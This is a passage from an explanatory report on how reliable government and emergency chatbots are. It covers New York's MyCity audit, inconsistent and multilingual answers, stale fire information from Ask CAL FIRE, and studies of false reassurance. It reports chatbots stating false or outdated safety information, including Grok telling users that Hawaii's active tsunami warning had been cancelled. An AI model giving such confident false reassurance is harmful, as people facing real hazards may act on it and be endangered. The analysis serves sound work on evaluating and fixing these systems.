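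The chatbot was also slow, which lengthens the wait for anyone who sensibly asks a question twice to check the answer. In the city's tests, the 90th-percentile response time for questions about 311 services, meaning the time within which nine in ten answers arrive, was between 12.4 and 16.2 seconds. The auditors compared this with a city standard of five seconds, but the office replied that the 50-second standard for complex transactions applied. The auditors objected that opening the chatbot is a simple task and that it took over 24 seconds in one test. They were right about opening it, but that doesn't show that composing an answer is also simple.

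### What 95% accuracy meant

The office rejected the auditors' findings on the chatbot. It said in its written reply that the chatbot was over 95% accurate week after week and produced almost no hallucinations, and that negative feedback came to about 2.25% of all responses. It defined hallucinations as false or fabricated answers, including any that drew on content outside the city's business pages and 311.

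The auditors recalculated the accuracy rate for August 2025 without regrading the answers and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. They divided the number of accurate answers by the number of questions asked, while the office had divided it by the smaller number of prompts "recorded".

At the lowest figure, 84.8%, the chatbot answered 848 of every 1,000 questions accurately. For those 848 to be 95% of the city's total, that total must be about 893, so the city's calculation left out about 107 questions. At 92.7%, it left out about 24. If the city's rate was above 95% in those weeks, it left out a larger share.

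The auditors didn't report what happened to the missing questions. If the chatbot refused them, the city's number leaves refusals out, as GOV.UK Chat's 90% does, and the auditors' number counts them as failures. Someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot in a storm needs the auditors' number, because a refusal doesn't help either. They also need to know how many of the failures were refusals and how many were false statements, because a person who gets a refusal can still turn on the radio. The office also left out answers it had marked "Room for Improvement", and nobody has published how many there were.

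The auditors and the office also used different denominators for user feedback. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but gave only 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported this as 71% negative. Dividing 50 by 2,200 gives about 2.3%, very close to the office's 2.25%, so the two sides were probably describing much the same ratings. The auditors rightly objected that the city was counting everyone who didn't give a rating as satisfied. But their own percentage covers only about 3% of the questions, and annoyed people may be more likely to respond. Because more than 2,100 questions received no rating, the true rate of dissatisfaction could be almost anything.

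The city's August report listed no inconsistent answers, which made the auditors doubt it. Their account is a little confusing, because they also write that the July and August reports flagged "inconsistent or inaccurate responses" as a problem to fix. Either way, a log that staff grade one answer at a time is a poor tool for finding inconsistency, because each answer may look fine until someone compares it with another answer to the same question.

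When the auditors recommended structured attempts to find the chatbot's flaws, the office said it already made them and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The auditors could not tell from the summary whether anyone had checked for inconsistent answers. Their own tests showed that the chatbot gave inconsistent answers, but not how often. They describe a handful of repeated and reworded questions without saying how many they tried, and they state that their results can't be projected to all of the chatbot's answers.

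By then the city had no plan to move the chatbot beyond its trial, and a new mayor soon ended it. Mayor Zohran Mamdani told a press conference on 28 January 2026 that the chatbot was "functionally unusable" and was costing the city around half a million dollars, according to Vice's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* (2026). He named cutting it as one way to help close a $12 billion budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that, according to his spokesperson, a member of the transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested the cut. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026 and left a notice saying that the test had ended.

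These questions were about restaurants, rent and summer camps, and were not asked during an emergency. Nobody has published a comparable audit of a government chatbot during a fire or a flood. But the faults did not depend on the subject, so a system that treats "nyc" and "NYC" differently might well do the same with "evac zone B" and "Evacuation Zone B".

### Being right every time

Accuracy figures normally count individual answers. But in an emergency, many people ask the same question in different words, and all of them need the right answer.

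Suppose four members of a family each ask whether their street has to evacuate. Each uses a different phrasing, and the chatbot answers each phrasing correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one phrasing makes a mistake on another no more or less likely, the chance that all four get the right answer is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66%

So about one time in three, somebody in the family gets a wrong answer. The chance improves quickly as single answers get better:

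| Each answer correct | All four correct, if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 97% | 89% |
| 99% | 96% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If the chatbot is wrong because a page is missing, it will probably get all four phrasings wrong. In the extreme case, it gets all four right 90% of the time and all four wrong the other 10%. Most systems probably get all four right between 66% and 90% of the time.

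Asking a chatbot the same question again is worthwhile if its errors vary between answers, because a second answer may contradict the first and put the person on guard. But if the chatbot repeats the same error, asking again only makes the wrong answer look more convincing. The person asking can't tell which kind of chatbot they're using.

Current models are far more capable than the GPT-4 that New York adopted in 2024, but they can still answer a question correctly once and get it wrong another time. Google researchers measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), using 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions, and a model passes a family only if it gets all four right across repeated attempts (Rojas,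 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The same five could solve every family when one success in several tries was enough, so they were capable of answering correctly but didn't do so reliably. Smaller, faster models did much worse, and one passed only 18.6% of the families. That result may matter more to a city than the best scores, because a chatbot that must answer thousands of people quickly and cheaply might well run on a smaller model.

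The errors also cluster, which supports the point about independence. Four versions with at least two attempts each give at least eight answers per family. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right about 78% of the time, and more attempts would lower that figure. The measured average of 85.8% is higher, evidently because the models kept failing on the same few families and handled the rest reliably.

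There are reasons to expect a text chatbot to do better than 85.8%, and one reason to expect worse. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures (though it also takes time). They also started with questions that at least one model had already got wrong, which makes the exam harder than an ordinary set of easy questions. But they tested the models without a search through official pages. A government chatbot has the model's inconsistency plus a retrieval step, with its cut-offs and changing data. Neither the exam nor the audit contains emergencies.

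### Asking in another language

A grandmother might also ask a question in Spanish while her grandson asks it in English, and both answers should have the same substance. In one common design, the system translates the question into English, searches, and translates the answer back. In another, it searches with an embedding model that works across languages. Either design can lose important distinctions. In American weather alerts, for example, a "watch" means that a hazard is possible, and a "warning" means that it is happening or about to happen. If a translation uses one word for both, some people will worry too early or too late.

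The clearest numbers come from the election study that found the Utah problem. de la Fuente and colleagues asked six chatbots 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states, once in English and once in Spanish, for 900 answers in each language. They checked the answers against official information they had compiled beforehand and found that 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish answers.

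| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete, all six chatbots | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5, the best of the six | 89% | 82% |
| Muse Spark, the weakest | 61% | 38% |

About 64% of the drop came from answers that were incomplete, vague or hedged, rather than false. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, but more often left out a deadline, exception or document that the voter would need. For the question "Can I vote by mail?", 42% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English. Literal translation caused some errors, such as confusing polling places with county election offices. In an emergency, a similar error could send people to the emergency management office instead of an evacuation centre.

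Some Spanish answers may also have been worse because the chatbot didn't search. Answers that cited no sources were much less reliable in both languages. Only about a third were complete overall, and fewer than one in ten in Spanish. The researchers think the model probably answered these from its training text without searching. An operator can avoid this by forcing the system to search every time, but would still have to check that the search works equally well for Spanish questions.

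The researchers asked each question only once, although they note that an LLM can give materially different answers to the same prompt. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap of 16 points across 900 answers per language. It could easily distort the result for one chatbot in one state, where each language has only 15 answers and a single answer moves the score by almost seven points. The analysts also reviewed, side by side, the pairs that differed most to check that they were grading both languages the same way. However, the study covers elections, and it tested general chatbots that search the open web. The gap might be smaller for a government chatbot that searches a small set of pages with good official translations, and larger for one whose official pages exist only in English.

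New York's auditors also tested MyCity in languages other than English but published no separate results for those languages. The city mentioned language problems in its own reports but gave no numbers.

There is less evidence from actual emergency services. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a system at a 911 centre in Ohio that translates text messages between residents and dispatchers. They call it LLM-based but could not establish exactly which model it uses. A human dispatcher reads every message and writes every reply, so the system isn't a chatbot, but a chatbot that accepts questions in many languages faces the same problem of understanding what people type.

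The service advertised 55 languages, but the list left out some of those most commonly spoken in the county, and people could send messages in non-Latin scripts only through the phone company AT&T. In September 2025, two of the researchers visited the centre with colleagues who speak Arabic and Nepali, and tested the system with the sort of spelling and phrasing people use in real messages.

Both colleagues had trouble using the system in their own languages. The software was designed for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, but people usually text in their own dialects, whose words and spellings the system struggled with. It nominally supported Nepali but recognised only the Devanagari script. Most of the area's Nepali speakers come from the Bhutanese-Nepali community and text almost entirely in Latin letters, as the Nepali colleague would. He was not sure how to use a Devanagari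 keyboard at all.

Two speakers on one afternoon can reveal a fault like this, but they can't show how often messages go wrong. Nobody at the centre knew either, because the supplier had given the staff no evaluation data and no human translator checked the messages, live or afterwards. Court and colleagues found no ongoing measurement of whether the tool shortened response times, its stated purpose.

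The centre prefers voice calls from people who can speak safely, and the city provides human interpreters for those calls. About 4,000 of the 670,000 calls in 2024 used an interpreter. Some local coverage nevertheless presented the new service as a replacement for interpreters, which could lead people to text when they would be better off calling.

The system also gave people no way to notice a bad translation. Dispatchers saw both the original message and the English version, but usually couldn't read the original. The person texting saw neither the translation nor the language the software had detected, and wasn't told that a machine was translating. People who think a human is reading their words have no reason to try simpler sentences or more standard spelling.

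## Keeping answers current

A chatbot can summarise an official page correctly, give everyone the same summary in every language, and still mislead people because conditions have changed since the page was published. An answer is stale if it was true when its source appeared but is no longer true when the user reads it or acts on it. The best-documented case comes from Cal Fire, California's state fire agency.

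### Ask CAL FIRE and the Ranch Fire

When Governor Gavin Newsom announced Ask CAL FIRE on 9 May 2025, Cal Fire's director, Joe Tyler, said that "fast-moving information is essential" in an era of fast-moving wildfires. According to the announcement, the chatbot would give "quick, reliable answers", but would draw them from information already on Cal Fire's website. CBS News reported in *Cal Fire debuts a new AI tool for Californians seeking wildfire information* that the chatbot could not transfer anyone to a representative.

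Citibot, a South Carolina company that sells chatbots to local governments, built Cal Fire's chatbot. The chatbot generates its answers from Cal Fire's main website and ReadyForWildfire.org. Before launch, Issac Sanchez, the agency's deputy chief of communications, and his team of about four people tested it with questions they expected from the public.

About a month after the launch, reporters tested the chatbot for The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot*. It correctly named the active fires and gave accurate basic information about the agency. The reporters then asked whether the Ranch Fire, which had burned 4,293 acres in San Bernardino County, was contained. The chatbot replied that the "latest" update, as of 10 June, showed 50% containment. By the reporters' count, that information was six days old, and the fire was by then 85% contained.

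Official records suggest the date was wrong too. The fire started on the afternoon of 10 June and was only 10% contained the next morning, according to Cal Fire's *Incident Update Ranch Fire* (2025). ABC7's *Apple Valley brush fire 50% contained; evacuation orders lifted* (2025) puts containment at 50% on the evening of 12 June, and Cal Fire's update of 15 June puts it at 85%. The chatbot must have used a page from after the morning of 11 June, so its information was at most about five days old. Cal Fire's updates list 10 June as the fire's start date, and the chatbot probably presented that as the date of the update.

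This mistake did little harm, because it made the fire look worse than it was. An outdated page is more dangerous in the first hours of a fire, when it describes a smaller fire than the one people are facing.

The reporters wrote that some of the answers they got were out of date but none were incorrect. That distinction helps an engineer looking for the cause. But someone who asks whether a fire is contained wants its current status, so the outdated answer of "50%" was wrong for that person.

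The chatbot also handled reworded questions badly. When asked "What should I have in my evacuation kit?", it listed supplies, but when asked about a "go bag", a "wildfire ready kit" or a "fire preparedness kit", it gave only a link, sometimes with a message that it wasn't sure. Two of those three terms appear on the site it was searching.

The chatbot could not report evacuation orders, and its answers only sometimes named law enforcement as the source of those orders. The update of 11 June listed the Ranch Fire's order in plain text, with the streets that bounded the area and the address of a shelter. Officials lifted the order later that day. Adding evacuation pages to the chatbot's index would not have been enough without frequent updates. If it had copied this page that morning and not updated its copy for five days, it would have kept telling people to leave for days after they could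 go home.

Sanchez agreed that people could reasonably expect the chatbot to answer questions about evacuations. If a fire had no evacuation orders, he said, the answer should be that "there doesn't appear to be any evacuations associated with this incident". The chatbot can safely say this only if it has just checked a live record. He asked the public to be patient while his team reviewed people's questions and corrected the answers. Some answers improved quickly. In early May the chatbot could not answer "What can you help me with?", but by mid-June it could list its subjects.

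### Whether Cal Fire needed a chatbot

In *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Cal Fire started with the technology instead of the problem. The institute proposes three simpler tools: an automatic feed that publishes containment figures as soon as crews report them, database links to the counties' evacuation systems, and an FAQ page with vetted answers. It blames Newsom's 2023 order telling state agencies to consider generative AI pilots, although Cal Fire told The Markup that the chatbot was independent of that order.

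R Street is right about the main point, since a database returns the same containment figure however people phrase the question. But it understates the work involved. California has 58 counties, and somebody would have to connect to each one's evacuation data and keep the connections running. A feed straight from the crews would also bypass the incident commander, who manages the fire response and has to approve information before Cal Fire releases it. R Street claims these tools would cost far less than a chatbot but gives no figures. Part of what it asks for already exists. Government Technology describes a fire map on Cal Fire's front page, which the agency continually updates with numbers from a network of information providers. The chatbot's answer about the Ranch Fire evidently did not come from data that current.

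Opus Research, an analyst firm that covers conversational software, defended the project. It thought the press coverage was disproportionate and the flaws were "real, but solvable". It suggested that the trouble with the kit questions might come from the wording of the documents or, if the chatbot matched questions to a fixed list of intents, from too few sample phrases. It called the outdated containment figure and the confusion over evacuation orders "a critical issue", but said more rigorous testing could probably fix it.

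Testing would have found the kit problem. The Ranch Fire problem was harder to catch because the fire had not started when Sanchez's team ran its tests. The team could have caught it only by changing a page and timing how long the chatbot's answers took to reflect the change.

The two positions are easy to combine. A chatbot can use an LLM to understand a misspelled question in any of 70 languages, then take a wildfire's containment figure from a database and the emergency kit list from a page that staff have approved.

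Little public evidence shows what has changed since 2025. Cal Fire planned to host the chatbot until at least 2027, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the June 2025 test. In an Instagram post, Cal Fire promotes the chatbot for questions about active incidents but tells people to follow their county sheriff and local emergency office for evacuation orders. That is sound advice, but it offers less than Sanchez said people could expect. *Reimagine Government Services with the Power of AI*, from the vendor Citibot, now advertises connections to internal databases, help in emergencies and a tool called Citibot Refresh that keeps content up to date. Cal Fire has not announced whether it uses any of these.

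### Where the delay enters

The agency's own page is the first source of delay. According to a disclaimer on Cal Fire's *Current Emergency Incidents* page, the agency can't guarantee updates on a set schedule because fighting the fire takes priority, and people shouldn't expect its sites to show the latest evacuations or fire movements minute by minute. A chatbot that draws on those sites can't provide up-to-the-minute information either.

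The gaps between updates can be long and uneven. Cal Fire's *Chloe Fire Status Update Reports* (2026) lists six updates between the morning of 2 July and the evening of 3 July. The shortest gap was 51 minutes and the longest just over 15 hours.

A program called a crawler then visits the agency's pages and copies them. If a crawler had visited the Chloe Fire's page only at midnight, its copy would have been current for a little over six hours on 3 July and out of date for the rest of the day. Citibot tells customers that updating their websites keeps its chatbot's knowledge current, but gives no figure for how soon a change reaches the chatbot.

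The stored index adds its own delay, because software has to process the copied page and delete the old passages. If it adds the new passages without deleting the old, the index holds both "the order is in force" and "officials have lifted the order", and the search may return either. If the search returns the old passage, an LLM instructed to rely on the retrieved text will repeat it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines this failure, which may occur even when the LLM would have answered correctly on its own.

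A chatbot can also retrieve information about the wrong fire when several share a name. Cal Fire's page *Ranch Fire* (2025) describes a 60-acre fire in San Bernardino County in March 2025, three months before the larger Ranch Fire in the same county. A third Ranch Fire started in Santa Clara County on 17 June, and Cal Fire reported it 60% contained that night. Someone in San Jose who asked a chatbot that evening whether "the Ranch Fire" was contained could have got the status of any of the three.

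Many systems also keep a cache, a store of finished answers to reuse when the same question comes in again. America.gov, for example, can reuse an answer for up to two hours. Caching saves money and helps systems handle surges, so operators are most tempted to use it during an emergency. They usually give each stored item a time to live, after which the system must fetch it again. *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* (Mao, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this method can't practically keep data fresh enough for real-time uses, and proposes an adaptive policy instead.

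Finally, a chatbot may reuse an answer from earlier in the same conversation. A person who asks about a road at two o'clock and again at six may get the two o'clock answer both times, because the LLM can reuse what is already in the conversation instead of searching again.

Delays can add up to hours even when no single step is unusually slow. Suppose officials close a road at 2:00 and the agency updates its page at 2:40, a minute after an hourly crawler has visited it. The crawler returns at 3:39 and the index is ready at 3:44. If someone asks about the road at 3:43, the system answers from the old copy and may store that answer for two hours. At 5:42, people could still be reading that the road is open.

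### What a delay costs

A simple model shows how much the delay matters. Let λ be the average number of times a fact changes per hour, and suppose that changes come at random at that rate. The chance that the fact has not changed *a* hours after the crawler copied it is:

*P*(*a*) = e^(−λ*a*)

If the index refreshes every *T* hours and people ask at random times, the age of the copy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*. The chance that the stored fact still holds is therefore the average of *P*(*a*) over that range:

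(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λ*a*) d*a* = (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

The list of closed roads near a fire might change every three hours on average, so λ is 1/3 per hour. With a daily refresh, λ*T* is 8 and the chance that an answer is current is about 12%. With a refresh every 15 minutes, λ*T* is 1/12 and the chance is about 96%. If the user then spends an hour packing the car before acting, each chance is multiplied by e^(−1/3), or about 0.72.

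| Refresh | Fact still holds when read | Fact still holds an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 12% | 9% |
| Every 6 hours | 43% | 31% |
| Every hour | 85% | 61% |
| Every 15 minutes | 96% | 69% |
| Live query with no delay | 100% | 72% |

The table's figures apply only if the agency's page is correct whenever it is crawled. If the page runs two hours behind events, every figure falls by almost half, and the 96% becomes 49%. Crawling more often can't make up for that delay, so an agency should measure the delay on its own website before it pays for more frequent crawling.

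The model also assumes that the rate of change is constant and that people ask at random times, but neither is true in an emergency. A fire may change little overnight and then change every half hour when the wind rises, which is also when most people ask. At that rate, an hourly refresh gives a 43% chance that an answer is current instead of 85%, so the table's figures are too high for the hours that matter most. The chance that a fact has changed also doesn't measure the harm from an outdated answer. Missing a new evacuation order is far more harmful than reporting 50% containment when the figure has risen to 55%.

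A crawler tuned to keep its pages as current as possible on average will neglect the fast-changing pages people need in a fire, unless those pages have their own schedule. Suppose it can make only two visits a day, and covers one page that changes daily on average and another that changes hourly. By the same arithmetic, visiting each page once keeps them current 63% and 4% of the time, an average of 34%. Spending both visits on the slow page raises the average to 39%, because that page is then current 79% of the time, even though the fast page never is. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, used more than four months of observations from 270 websites to study how best to refresh copies of outside data, and found that the choice of policy made a large difference.

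### The freshness ceiling

The last row of the table can't be improved by refreshing faster. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, call this limit the freshness ceiling. They divide the age of a fact at the moment of action into two parts. The freshness gap runs from the last check of the fact to the decision, and the execution gap runs from the decision to the action. With a constant rate of change, the chance that the fact holds when the person acts is:

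e^(−λ × freshness gap) × e^(−λ × execution gap)

The first factor can't exceed 1, so the product can't exceed the second factor. For our road list and a user who acts an hour later, that limit is 72%.

An answer goes out of date sooner when it depends on several facts. A family driving to a shelter needs the road to be open, the shelter to have space and the fire to stay away from the route. If each of these changes independently, once every three hours on average, the chance that none has changed after an hour is e^(−1), or about 37%.

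Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages are rough because real facts change in bursts, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula. If a fact changes after people have made a decision, only information that reaches them after that decision can protect them from the change.

The test used five LLMs and invented decisions, such as choosing a restaurant that later loses power. When the models started with perfect information and received no updates, they were right in exactly the share of cases where nothing important changed, between 36% and 50%, which follows almost by definition. In the hardest set of 128 decisions, models switched to the better option at least 90% of the time once they received the decisive notice.

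The difficult part was getting each notice to the decision it affected. A system that matched notices against the text of the decision delivered only 37.5% of those that used another name for something the decision depended on. A highway department might likewise announce the closure of "Route 18" when the chatbot has told a family to take "the valley road". The system delivered only 12.5% of notices about something the decision depended on indirectly, such as the substation that powered the restaurant's district. Having a model list, when it made each decision, the events that would change it worked much better and delivered 92% of the decisive notices.

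Some models then misread the dates. Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B abandoned every plan whose related disruption had ended before the plan began, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of them. A small model that a city runs to save money could warn people away from a road that reopened hours ago. Ordinary software can compare the times instead. In one set of 75 decisions, a simple rule that dropped notices starting too late raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85% to 92%, though with so few cases the gain could be due to chance.

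All this is a reason for government chatbots to send follow-up messages. After telling someone that their street has no evacuation order, a chatbot could offer to text them if that changes, or at least tell them how to sign up for the county's alerts. An anonymous chat window on a website can't reach people after they close it, but Citibot already sells text alerts that residents can opt into.

### Whether models know when to look again

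An LLM that could tell which of its facts were out of date could fetch new ones without being told. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from archives that hardly change to stock markets that change by the second. In each conversation, the model had already looked something up before the user asked a question that depended on it. The researchers varied how much time had passed and asked at least five people whether the model should look again or answer from what it had. They kept the 3,016 cases on which people clearly agreed.

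The score averages two rates: how often a model looked again when people thought it should, and how often it didn't when people thought it needn't. Guessing scores 50%. The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without time stamps on the messages, and none passed 65% with them. Adding time stamps mostly made models look things up more often in every kind of case, including those where nothing would have changed. Models also looked again more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of messages to estimate elapsed time.

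Letting models reason before they answered hardly helped. In one family of models, fewer than 4% of the written reasoning traces mentioned a time stamp. A general reminder in the prompt to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect, and a detailed prompt with examples helped only a few advanced models. Training smaller models on such cases raised their scores a lot. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much stronger, so current scores may well be higher.

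*How often do Answers Change?* (2026) reports a similar weakness for single questions. Models struggle to decide when to search unless something signals that a question needs current information. The paper's 4,031 questions are labeled by how often the answer changes and whether that rate depends on the context. For "Is the river road open?", the rate would depend on context, because the answer may stay the same all summer and then change hourly in a flood.

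Developers can specify in the model's instructions when it should search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a prompt from one of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models that tells it to search when a question is time-sensitive, such as one about news or weather, or concerns the user's location. The model still has to recognise such questions. A government chatbot has a narrower job than a general assistant, so its operator can instead have ordinary code query the live record whenever a message mentions a hazard, a road or an evacuation. The extra queries are a small burden compared with the harm of missing an evacuation order.

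### Ways of updating, and who works them at night

Operators have seven main ways to limit outdated answers. Most of them rely on a person at some point, and because emergencies can happen at any time, those methods need someone who can act at any hour.

| Mechanism | How it works | Who must be able to act at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled crawling | A program copies the pages at fixed intervals | An on-call engineer, if a crawl fails or can't wait |
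| Pushed updates | The website signals the index whenever staff publish a change | The duty information officer who edits the page |
| Live queries | The chatbot reads the alert or evacuation record when somebody asks | The official who enters the order, and an engineer if the feed stops |
| Expiry times | Software withholds a fact after a set time | The official who can confirm or renew it |
| Time stamps | The answer shows when the source last changed | Nobody, if software copies the time from the record |
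| Pinned notice | An approved message replaces generated text on a subject | A duty officer with authority to publish |
| Off switch | A fixed page of official links and numbers replaces the chatbot | A duty officer, with a named deputy |

Crawling is good enough for advice on clearing brush. Pushed updates, in which a website sends a signal when a page changes, remove most of the crawler's delay. But they work only for websites whose owners agree to send the signal, and a state agency can't make a county do so. Signals can also get lost, so the crawler should keep running as a backup.

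Live queries are the best choice for alerts and evacuation orders because they avoid the crawl and the index. Cal Fire already publishes its incident data in a form that software can read, though it offers developers no support. The chatbot would have to match the fire's location and start date as well as its name, or it would confuse the three Ranch Fires. A live query also returns outdated information until someone updates the record. If a sheriff announces an order over the radio and enters it in the system 40 minutes later, the chatbot will give the old status for those 40 minutes.

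Expiry times require someone to recheck a fact. Under the model above, a fact's lifetime should be no longer than −ln(0.9)/λ to be at least 90% sure that it still holds. For the road list, that is 19 minutes. Nobody will renew each entry by hand that often all night, so short lifetimes are practical only where a live feed renews the entries automatically. When a fact expires, the chatbot should tell the user that it has no current information and name the source to check. It must not treat an expired record of an evacuation order as proof that the order has ended.

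A time stamp helps readers judge how current an answer is, but it has to be the right one, as the Ranch Fire answer shows. A page can list when a fire started, when an official observed something and when staff published the update, and the crawler adds the time it copied the page. The software should copy the publication time from the record and print it beside the fact, rather than let the LLM choose a date. The system should use words like "latest" and "currently" only when it has just checked for updates.

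A pinned notice is for the minutes when officials know something that no page or feed yet contains. It has to replace the generated text, because a warning above a contradictory answer leaves the reader to choose between them. Agencies can write most of the notice in advance and translate it into the main local languages, so that the duty officer only has to fill in a place and a time. The notice also needs an expiry time so that it doesn't stay up once it is out of date.

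The off switch is for when the chatbot is giving dangerous answers and nobody knows why. Turning everything off also removes advice that is still correct, such as on smoke and pets, in every language the chatbot handles, so it is better to have a separate switch for questions about current conditions. The officer on duty should be able to use it without calling the vendor. Citibot maintains the technology for its customers and promises to resolve problems promptly, which works well for a small city in normal conditions. A contract for emergency use should state how quickly the vendor must resolve problems and give the agency its own switch.

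Fire agencies and county emergency offices generally have somebody on duty at night already. Giving that person control of the pinned notice and the off switch, and having them practise with both before the fire season, costs much less than creating a new night post. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four people working 40 hours each can cover, and Sanchez's whole testing team was about that size.

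## False reassurance and false alarms

False reassurance is an answer that says or implies there is no alert or hazard while an official alert is active. For example, a chatbot with no access to official alerts can tell someone that conditions are calm when a warning is already in force. A false alarm is the opposite error, an answer that reports a hazard when no official alert is active. Testers have to measure both, because a chatbot that always warned of a hazard would never give false reassurance but would raise a false alarm whenever no alert was active.

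### Errors during real emergencies

The best-documented case involves Grok, a consumer chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X. On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast led to tsunami alerts around the ocean, and Grok repeatedly told users that the authorities had cancelled Hawaii's warning. According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), the authorities issued the warning at 2:43 p.m. That evening, Grok wrote that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled it at 3:23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe". The center kept the warning active until after 10:30 p.m., and waves reached the islands during the evening. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, also reports that Grok told users the alerts were cancelled.

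There had been no cancellation, so the answer was not simply out of date. Four minutes later, Grok correctly told another user that warnings were active and evacuations were under way.

People also complained about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. The evidence for these complaints is thinner, and one critic had forced a summary to appear by adding "+ai" to the search. Google replied that its search updates quickly and that it now showed a dedicated alert to people searching about the tsunami.

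Consumer chatbots can make such mistakes because they don't search the web for every question. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don’t They?*, automated routing controls when they search, and it can skip a search even when the training text isn't enough. The companies don't disclose how the routing works.

Chatbots do well on ordinary news questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a two-week audit in February 2026 in which six chatbots answered 150 multiple-choice questions a day, based on that day's BBC reporting. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and Grok 4 got 95.0%. But accuracy fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. Frightened people often ask questions like this, such as "now that they've cancelled the warning, can I go back for the dog?" when the warning is still in force.

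There seems to be no verified report of a government chatbot denying an active alert, though that may only mean that few people have tested these chatbots during emergencies. The closest case is Ask CAL FIRE, which The Markup found could not tell users about evacuation orders.

Officials can also spread a chatbot's error themselves, as the county emergency manager in Alabama did with the inaccurate hurricane graphic in October 2026. Laura Myers, the expert who described it to Bittle, said the manager wanted people to focus on the county's risk, and the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". Her account is second-hand, from a meteorologist, and doesn't include the name of the county or the chatbot. Most emergency agencies don't let staff use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think many staff already do.

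### Replaying real weather alerts

Incidents like these can't show how often a chatbot falsely reassures people. The only direct measurement so far comes from *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026), a small study by an independent researcher. The study began during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, when Fadurudeen was testing Stormwise, his open-source program that gives a voice assistant advice on severe weather. A version without alert data stated that there were no active alerts, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

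The weather service's feed lists only active alerts, so he had to record them as they happened. From 19 to 23 October 2026, his software checked 61 US cities and six foreign ones every ten minutes. He then built 117 cases: 69 with an active alert, 32 in US cities with none, and 16 outside the United States, where the weather service has no coverage. Each case stored the alerts and the weather at that moment, so he could replay the same situation through five versions of the system, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6:

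- **Full system:** the alerts, with Stormwise's own prompt.
- **Alerts only:** the same alerts, with a neutral prompt that did not explain how to handle a day without any.
- **Blind:** the neutral prompt and no alerts.
- **Blind with disclosure:** the same, plus an instruction to say that it could not see live alerts and to point to official sources.
- **Plain question:** only "What should I do to prepare in" followed by the place.

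Every version except the plain question required a structured answer that included a main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme", and a list of steps. Fadurudeen read all 342 responses to the alert cases and sorted them by hand, with the version names hidden.

| Response while an alert was active | Full system | Alerts only | Blind | Blind with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged correctly with the alert | 58 | 65 | 17 | 9 |
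| Falsely reassured | 0 | 0 | 26 | 31 |
| Played down the alert | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Addressed a different hazard | 4 | 2 | 19 | 13 |
| Said it could not see alerts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Gave no real answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 66 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

The false reassurance rate was 37.7% for the blind version, 44.9% for the blind version with disclosure, and zero for both versions that received alerts. The plain question never produced false reassurance, but only because in all 69 cases the model asked what the user was preparing for.

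The responses described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, but none said outright that there was no alert, so the error from Tucson did not recur. Such indirect reassurance is hard to catch, and an automated text search found only 4 of the 57 cases. Some of the descriptions may have been accurate, because the blind versions still received the current weather and the sky can be clear for hours after a flood warning takes effect.

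The blind version also engaged correctly with 17 of the 69 alerts, presumably by guessing from the place, season and weather. Users cannot tell a lucky guess from an answer based on the alert.

The study has serious limits. Fadurudeen, the only rater, built the system and had entered it in a contest with prize money. He also changed the labels after seeing a result. In a first yes-or-no pass, 6 of the full system's 66 responses (9.1%) counted as false reassurance. He then wrote a seven-category scheme that classed those six as either playing down the alert or engaging with it correctly, and the rate fell to zero. He discloses the change and applied the new scheme to every response.

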